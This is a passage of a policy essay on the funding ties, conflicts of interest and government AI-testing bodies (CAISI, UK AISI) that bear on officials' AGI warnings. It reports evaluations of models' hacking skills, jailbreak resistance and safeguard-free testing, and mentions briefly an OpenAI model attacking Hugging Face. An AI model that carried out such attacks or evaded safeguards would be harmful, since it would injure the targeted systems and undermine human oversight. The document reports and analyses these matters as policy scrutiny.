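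Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and didn't steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic in 2021, promised to put any profit back into philanthropy.

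These were reasonable answers, but Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant. The flat denial of screening is also harder to accept because Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document doesn't prove that anybody screened for belief.

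The Senate offices mostly said that fellows don't decide policy. Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides supervised his fellow, and Todd Young's spokesperson said Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Politico showed that fellows had access and worked on AI, but it didn't show that any senator had changed position because of a fellow.

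Horizon had listed its fellows on its own website, where Politico got some of its information, but that did little to protect the programme. A few days later, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), in Fortune, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". Facts on a nonprofit's website are public, but a senator's colleagues and constituents are unlikely to have seen them, and will reasonably wonder why they had to learn them from a reporter. An office could therefore name the fellow's funder whenever it publishes something the fellow worked on.

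Alstott provided a worse example. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a philanthropic network, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship "off the public internet". RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final. That may well be true, but the request looks terrible when the accusation is hidden influence.

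Two years later the accusation was much the same, but the focus had moved from licensing to chip export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, also run by Moskovitz and his wife, had given Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office didn't respond when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon repeated that it took no policy positions and said its "many donors" spanned the political spectrum.

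Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited some too. Unlike most groups linked to effective altruism, the programme kept the trust of offices in both parties. Despite its disclosures, critics kept arguing about the fellows' funding instead of their work. Horizon probably survived because Congress badly needed the expertise. Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day have enough specialists of its own to make such fellowships unnecessary.

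### The letter to NIST

The House Science Committee also had a Horizon fellow working on AI when Politico published its report. Two months later the committee's leaders wrote one of the harshest official criticisms of AI safety research up to that time, so any attempt to win the committee over through the fellow had failed.

The letter went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that was setting up the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Six members signed it on 14 December 2023: the Science Committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of two subcommittees. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) includes extracts from the letter, which described findings in the field as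 "often self-referential" and not improved by expert criticism. The members wanted NIST to award research money openly, hold recipients to ordinary scientific standards and brief the committee on its plans.

The lawmakers didn't name the organisations they were worried about. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that RAND was one of them, based on two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major technology company. Both also said the committee disliked RAND's links to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk. A source at a technology company has an interest in discrediting people who want to regulate technology companies, so this part of the story is somewhat less reliable too.

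Some evidence supported the claim. The lawmakers had cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons in a footnote as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. Lucas's spokesperson, Heather Vaughan, said on the record that NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it planned to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST didn't mention those plans at a public session on 17 November or a staff briefing on 11 December. Neither Vaughan nor NIST would say whether RAND was one of the two groups. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

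The lawmakers' written complaint was about secrecy and scientific quality, and it would have been fair whoever funded RAND. The press raised the issue of the donor, and many later accounts treat the two issues as one accusation.

The committee's leaders didn't turn against the institute. In February 2024, three of the six signers, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined three other members in requesting an extra $10 million for it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). After a hearing that May, Lucas sent NIST written questions about the institute's proposed $50 million budget and the late arrival of its vision document. None of his questions recorded in NIST (2024) mentioned RAND.

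Later awards went to other organisations. In September 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a centre on AI measurement, through an existing grant programme. In April 2025 NIST invited bids for work on testing the chemical and biological capabilities of AI models and promised "full and open competition". NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists five winners: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, Signature Science and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has also funded. They shared agreements worth at most $3 million.

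The evidence is too thin to conclude that the letter stopped the grant to RAND or made NIST hold competitions. Congress cut NIST's research account by $33 million in 2024, and $12.3 million of the cut fell on grants and similar awards, mostly ones the agency had not yet made. A planned grant could have been dropped for lack of money. Competition is also normal in federal contracting. If the letter did change NIST's behaviour, it made the procedure more open, which was all the lawmakers had asked for, and did not exclude everyone with a tie to Open Philanthropy.

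Criticism of RAND continued in September 2024, when Cruz wrote to Matheny about what he called RAND's "outsized role" in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A RAND spokesperson had earlier described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz asked for a full account of that role, a list of RAND staff who had worked for the government, and every federal grant related to AI or misinformation since January 2021, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

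### What experiments on disclosure found

In the best-known experiment on the subject, knowing about an adviser's financial interest made people worse at judging the advice, contrary to what Skaggs and Cruz both assumed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in six jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers disclosed this second incentive to only some of the estimators.

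| What advisers were paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew of the conflict guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with a little over $3 for those who didn't. But advisers who knew about the disclosure raised their figures by $4, which more than offset the estimators' extra caution. Estimators earned the least and advisers earned the most when the conflict was disclosed.

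Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say and exaggerate to make up for it, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also feel that an honest disclosure gives them moral permission to push harder. A senator who begins a speech by naming the donors behind a fellow's research could be tempted to exaggerate for both reasons.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure fell when a third party made the disclosure or the listener could decide in private. If this applies in Congress, donors' names are better listed on a form that staff read before the hearing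 than in a witness's opening remarks.

Disclosure sometimes has no effect. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at a medical journal that covered more than 3,000 reviews of nearly 1,500 manuscripts. The reviewers were specialists whose job was to find reasons for doubt. Some received the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and others did not, but the two groups gave the papers almost identical marks, even when the authors had reported commercial conflicts.

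Doctors in another study probably distrusted company-funded research too much. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American internists summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied each trial's rigour and stated funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the funder was a drug company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. Doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as well as weak ones. Some distrust of company research is sensible, but a careful trial should lose less credibility than a careless one. Similarly, a senator who sees a philanthropy's name on a test of an AI model may dismiss a result that any competent laboratory could reproduce.

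Disclosure seems to help more when advisers can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. When advisers knew they would have to disclose a conflict, more of them refused the incentive, which improved their advice. This is probably the best argument for extending the House form to private grants. Some witnesses would rather turn down a grant than list it, and the others would at least have to explain why they took it.

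These studies of coins and drug trials may not carry over to AGI warnings. None of them had legislators as listeners or AI experts as advisers, and the advisers in the coin experiment had no reputation to protect. An official who exaggerates year after year may lose credibility in a way that a student in a laboratory doesn't. Robertson found that laypeople benefited from disclosure when unbiased advice was also available, but officials have little unbiased advice about AGI to turn to, so disclosure may help them less.

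### Recusal, divestment and refusing company money

Giving up a financial tie is harder than disclosing it. Recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect one's interests, suits a judge or a procurement officer, who can hand a case to a colleague. It's a poor fit for an official who wants to warn about AGI, because someone who steps back from AI policy is no longer in a position to give the warning.

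Selling the investment avoids that problem. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, had backed dozens of AI startups, including Anthropic, when the British government made him the first chair of its AI taskforce (later UK AISI) in June 2023. Two months earlier, he had called in the Financial Times for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". He agreed to give up his personal stakes in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. He may have given up an enormous gain, given how much Anthropic's value grew over the next three years. It is hard to accuse someone who gives up that much of warning about AI for the money. Hogarth could not give up his friendships and professional history in the same way, and these were a large part of what qualified him for the job.

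Selling only some holdings is less convincing. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, sold many technology holdings when he became the White House AI czar and received an ethics waiver for the rest. *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (New York Times, 2025) counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among the investments he had kept. Sacks denied any conflict and said he had followed the rules. He was playing down the danger while Hogarth was warning of it, but in both cases listeners want to know whether the speaker would gain from being believed, and someone who still has hundreds of stakes probably would.

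Donors can give up investments too. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Washington Examiner reported this in the same article that called him a major investor in the company. He can no longer profit personally from the shares, but the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well, so a critic can still say that the funder of AI safety groups has an interest in an AI company. He would have cut the tie more fully by selling the stake and giving the proceeds to causes unrelated to AI.

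The accusations continued. In September, the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported that critics saw a coordinated campaign of alarm and that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI.

The evaluator METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and computing credits, which it could hardly work without. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, raised about $38 million for a joint effort by METR and RAND, of which $17 million was for METR.

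Because METR doesn't charge labs a fee, it can publish a result they dislike without losing income. A lab can still refuse METR access next time, which may be the stronger threat. Foundation for Freedom Online and other critics also turned to METR's other ties instead. Even so, refusing company money is worth doing, because a fair-minded senator can check it and it removes the most direct way for a lab to buy a verdict.

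### Lawmakers' own investments

Legislators who ask witnesses about money have financial interests of their own. In *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry*, published by the investigative site Sludge, Moore (2026) counted at least 105 members of Congress, about one in five, whose households held investments in AI developers, chipmakers, data centre companies and similar firms. At least 44 of these members sat on committees that deal with subjects such as AI safety, chips and trade with China. The holdings were worth between $75 million and $287 million, a wide range because members report their assets only in bands.

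In *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*, Moore and Shaw (2026) raised the count to 106 in October and the value to between $82.8 million and $325 million. The household of Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, accounted for more than a third of that value. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the commission developing House Democrats' AI policy, reported household holdings of $8.5 million to $38 million. The husband of Lisa McClain, a member of the House Republican leadership, bought up to $250,000 of stock in Elon Musk's xAI days before the Pentagon announced a major agreement with the company. Moore and Shaw point out that no law stops members from owning shares in companies they oversee.

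These holdings don't fit the usual accusation against officials who warn about AGI. Most of the money is in large companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet, which would probably lose value if Congress slowed down AI. A member who owns Nvidia shares and calls for a slowdown is arguing against their own financial interest, and should say so. A member's motives need more explaining if they own the shares and dismiss the danger. This is less certain for a proposal such as licensing, which could help a few leading developers and hurt newcomers.

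The counts measure members' financial exposure to AI, not its effects. Moore and Shaw suggest that members may be considering their own portfolios instead of the public interest, but they don't compare the votes of members who own AI shares with those of members who don't. Large technology companies also make up so much of the stock market that wealthy people are likely to own shares in them, whatever their opinions.

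The Congressional Research Service has reviewed proposals from 2025 and 2026 that would ban members of Congress from owning or trading certain assets, let them use blind trusts, or make their disclosures easier for the public to see. A member who wants to warn about AGI can sell any AI shares before speaking, without waiting for these proposals to pass. Selling would remove an obvious line of attack, but the member could no longer claim that the warning hurts their own portfolio.

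The president's investments have drawn the same criticism. In a letter of 12 August, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed shares that Trump had bought shortly before his administration announced deals or policies that favoured the companies. For example, he bought stock in Nvidia and its rival AMD on 6 January 2026. Warren asked whether he was using his office to enrich himself, and a month later he called the danger from AI a hoax.

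### Campaign money

Election spending is harder for an official to give up, because much of it never goes to the official. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterms. The money went to industry-affiliated super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors.

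The total combines money from opposing sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The side that wanted fewer rules therefore had far more money, and the industry as a whole was not funding warnings about AI. But the best-known gift on the safety side came from an AI company, which makes it harder to show that concern about AGI is independent of the labs.

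A candidate can return a donation but can't undo an advertisement that an outside group has already broadcast. Suppose Public First Action supports a senator who has warned about AGI for years. Opponents can truthfully say that Anthropic helped to elect the senator, even if the senator never asked for the help and the warnings came first. The senator's defence is a dated public record of the same position from before the money arrived or, better still, a vote against something Anthropic wanted.

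## Testing the models in government laboratories

Officials who have given up every financial tie to AI companies may still depend on them for information, because the companies hold most of the evidence about AI. When public employees test a model themselves, often before its release, officials can cite those findings instead of repeating a company's claims. The two best-known testers are CAISI, part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, and its British counterpart, UK AISI. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

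### Where the company still has a say

Government testers need access to the model, but an unreleased model usually runs on computers its developer controls, and in the United States the developer can refuse the government access. Under the terms President Trump set in June 2026 in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before handing the model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

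Voluntary access is a problem because companies probably don't refuse at random. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and that developers refuse testing for half of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The government then tests 82 models, of which 10, or about 12%, are dangerous. Of the 18 it doesn't test, 10, or about 56%, are dangerous. A refusal would then be a serious warning, provided that people heard about it. In August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a key role in the new testing programme, wanted access to all AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

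The company has less control over the tests themselves. Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, it can't pick whichever tests suit it, and this is probably the most valuable thing about government testers. But to find out the most a model can do, the testers want a version without the safeguards (training and filters) that make it refuse dangerous requests. Only the developer can supply that version of a closed model.

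Companies also supply some of the tests. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for judging the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. This is a sensible way for a small agency to get tests, but an official who cites a DualChem result should expect questions about Scale.

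Government testers may not be free to publish their results. CAISI has nondisclosure agreements with leading developers, including OpenAI and xAI, according to *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. The June order also makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements. These rules protect trade secrets that a company would otherwise refuse to share. But a senator may then hear only that the government has tested a model and is worried, and must trust the official, who trusts the agency. The main reason for preferring a government result to a company's word was that outsiders could check it, and under these rules they can't.

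Finally, the official has to turn a test result into a warning. Government tests mostly measure particular skills, such as writing code that breaks into a computer, but a warning about AGI concerns a much wider range of abilities, often in systems that nobody has built yet. A hacking test can show that one part of the danger already exists, but the official still has to argue for the other parts.

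### CAISI's agreements with the labs

CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every leading developer. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

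On 5 May 2026 NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which filled most of the gap in coverage. Government staff could test models before and after release, and could do some of the work in classified settings. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with AI and national security. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards for these tests.

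NIST also said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The public has seen far fewer than that. An official can use the number to show that CAISI has experience, but not that AI is dangerous. To judge the danger, listeners would need to know what the testers found in at least some of the 40 cases and whether any company changed its plans.

Later in May the Commerce Department took down the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI policy, so a critic of the AI safety network could discount the article's account of CAISI's troubles. But letters from members of Congress and reports by other news organisations also contain several of its facts.

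### Tests of Chinese models

Much of what CAISI has published is about Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it released an evaluation comparing the performance and censorship of DeepSeek's models with those of American models. It released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Senator Budd later praised this work for exposing "significant security vulnerabilities" and helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software.

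Two more evaluations followed in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable such model in the world when it came out in June. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

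CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help write attack code and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But the model seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, whether through jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) or hostile instructions planted in material it reads while working. CAISI added that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

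The second evaluation covered Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. CAISI and the British institute tested it jointly, using two main exercises, and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. It gets credit for partial progress, so it can score fairly well without completing an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but neither achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target.

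"The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. Its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on V8, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

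The testers called the comparison preliminary and disclosed its weaknesses. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

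### Which findings met hard questions

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, posted that the Kimi K3 report showed America still leading in AI. He was right that the American models did much better. He left out that Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2, the previous month's best open-weight model at hacking, and had completed the whole simulated attack once.

In the technical press, TechInformed noted that the test could not show how reliably Kimi K3 would attack real companies, and The Decoder also pointed out the lack of active defenders. One user of these models argued online that the British tests tend to understate the ability of unusual models. The testers had limited Kimi K3 to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt on the network, and the user suspected that it reached this limit before it had done its best. If so, the report exaggerated the American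 lead. These were fair objections to a finding that suited American companies, but they came from journalists and an anonymous commenter, without political backing.

The same table could also support a warning about advanced AI. The American models carried out complete attacks on about half of the V8 flaws, and the two best ones completed the simulated network attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. An official could say that the most dangerous models in the government's own hacking tests were American, while Lutnick cited the same gap as good news. Neither reading is dishonest, but an official who uses only one should expect an opponent to cite the other.

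CAISI's tests of American models had less influence when they might have justified restraining the developers. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a peripheral part in these decisions. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed CAISI's director on its technical capabilities. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between people who had influence with the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Bessent, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

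This makes it hard to say whether findings that supported restraint faced tougher scrutiny than flattering ones. CAISI published the Kimi K3 numbers along with its methods, so outsiders could criticize them. The argument over Mythos and Fable was mainly among officials and executives, and any who thought CAISI's tests were badly designed apparently didn't need to show it. In this case CAISI failed the first of the four tests of a successful practice, whether opponents answer the evidence, because they could ignore it.

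### The publishing halt of 2026

The executive order of 2 June gave the most sensitive testing to the security agencies. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, about the process as a whole, but neither Commerce nor NIST is among those the director must consult when deciding which models are covered.

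On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as concerns about national security grew. Later reports said the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, which is a reasonable argument for removing the details of an attack but not for withholding all findings. The Kimi K3 report shows that testers can publish scores, methods and caveats without those details.

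CAISI lost two leaders within about three months. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned.

Ted Budd, a Republican, was apparently the first senator to object in writing. In a letter dated 26 June, Budd (2026) asked the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, that the leading labs trust CAISI's experts, and that its public reports show how Chinese models compare with American ones. Budd also wondered in September whether AI companies were stirring up demand for their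 own security products. He distrusted the companies' warnings but wanted the government's test results made public, which is about the best response an official could hope for from a sceptic. But his letter doesn't mention AGI, and most of his case for CAISI was about competition with China.

Despite the halt, CAISI released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 on 23 July, and updated the Kimi K3 results on 12 August. The administration may have quietly relaxed the instruction, or it may never have meant it to cover foreign models. Either way, the public had easier access to the government's assessments of Chinese models than to its assessments of American ones.

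Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, thought even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models had become less informative. In his 13 August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he cited reports that CAISI had dropped its findings on censorship and propaganda. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations as appropriate. The main findings released in July fit Khanna's complaint, since they are about capabilities, safeguards and security. Khanna asked why the White House had removed CAISI's leaders, why the pages about the testing agreements had disappeared, and what had justified blocking the reports. He also quoted the July finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, whereas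 Lutnick had cited the report's reassuring findings.

He wanted answers from Lutnick by 1 September, but the problems he listed remained in November. CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was running both organisations. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Budd had not received what he asked for either.

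The rules for the new testing programme are also secret. The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text a week later. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group then went to court. On 30 October the government replied that all 60 pages it had found were exempt from disclosure. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". When an official says that a model has passed government review, listeners therefore can't read the procedure the official is referring to.

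In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage CAISI, and a White House official said that coordination with Commerce had been a problem. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

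Some critics feared the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might get CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. A better-funded laboratory would help an official looking for evidence, but the evidence would be less persuasive if the White House chose which results to release.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

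No statute describes what CAISI must do, so any administration can redirect it. On 18 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to change that. His co-sponsors included Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The committee said it approved the bill later that month by 29 votes to none. The bill would rename CAISI once more, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call (2026) reported. Congress had given CAISI up to $10 million for 2026.

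Obernolte thought CAISI needed about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Sources told Transformer that a House rule limiting how much a bill could authorise had also been an obstacle. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. She and Obernolte had both signed the 2023 letter to NIST, and both still backed CAISI.

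The amendment most relevant to AGI, from California Democrat George Whitesides, would have CAISI assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. Many AGI warnings depend on the idea that such systems will speed up their own development, and the published numbers on this now come mostly from the AI labs. If CAISI measured this every year by a fixed method, an official could cite a trend instead of a chief executive's forecast. The committee passed the amendment by voice vote.

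In July, Kratsios told the committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". Earlier in the year he had wanted it to concentrate on standards, MeriTalk reported. At the hearing he called testing models important work and spoke of recruiting talented people for "tours of duty" in government. But this change of emphasis came the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte also cited the attack as a reason to hurry. The strongest evidence at the hearing for expanding government testing therefore came from a company's own disclosure rather than a government test.

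The bill would not remove the main weakness of CAISI's work, because companies would still choose whether to let it test their models and it could not regulate them. The bill has not become law, and as of August Modern Action listed the committee's vote as the latest action on it. The draft Great American AI Act would go further. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations to audit the leading models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

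### The British institute

UK AISI also has no power to regulate and depends on access to American companies' models, but it has been far more visible, partly because it has more money. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press put the budget ratio at about eight to one. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts part of a $10 million government loan to CAISI, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Mahmood said in April that CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees and at least 21 tasks from the administration.

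An official who warns about the most advanced AI needs results about American models, and the British institute publishes them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the institute tested its hacking skills. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports further progress on security puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, and describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. Anthropic had reasons to welcome these findings, since they amount to a government certificate that its product is powerful. But the testers chose the tasks and published the results under their own name, so a minister could cite them without relying on Anthropic's description of its model.

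The institute has also published an analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking, and found that the gap had shrunk during 2026. Clark (2026) drew attention to the result in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an obvious interest in the finding, but readers can check the institute's own analysis without relying on him. Lutnick's message about Kimi K3 is compatible with the British analysis, since a lead can be large and still be shrinking.

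The companies' own reports are another measure of influence. When a leading lab releases a model, it normally publishes a system card or model card describing the model's abilities, risks and testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. This is good evidence that the British testers had real access and found things the companies thought worth reporting. The disclosures are also more credible because a company gains little by advertising that a government found flaws in its product.

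The absence of CAISI findings from the companies' documents is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because the companies decide what goes into them. CAISI also did some of its testing in classified settings, and it may have told the companies about flaws that they were not allowed to describe. Either way, an American official can't cite unpublished findings in a public warning.

The British institute also has better connections within its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings feed into regulation. In the summer of 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Critics could say these links compromise the institute's independence from ministers, much as others said of CAISI's new links to the White House.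 The British arrangement looks better mainly because the institute has continued to publish.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain has an unusually good laboratory to support such a warning, but the laboratory's existence doesn't make the warning credible. The hacking results for Mythos and Kimi K3 could not support Burnham's claim on their own, because they measure attacks on computer systems and his claim was about AI that designs better AI. A skeptical listener would need a named test of that ability, with a result that others could examine.

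### Testers who need the labs

Many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned by building them. Most of CAISI's staff are engineers and machine learning experts who have worked at leading AI companies, research universities or startups. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. A sceptical senator could reasonably object that these testers have friends at the labs, may want to go back there, and need the labs' goodwill to get access to the next model. A tester who embarrasses a company could lose both that access and a future job offer.

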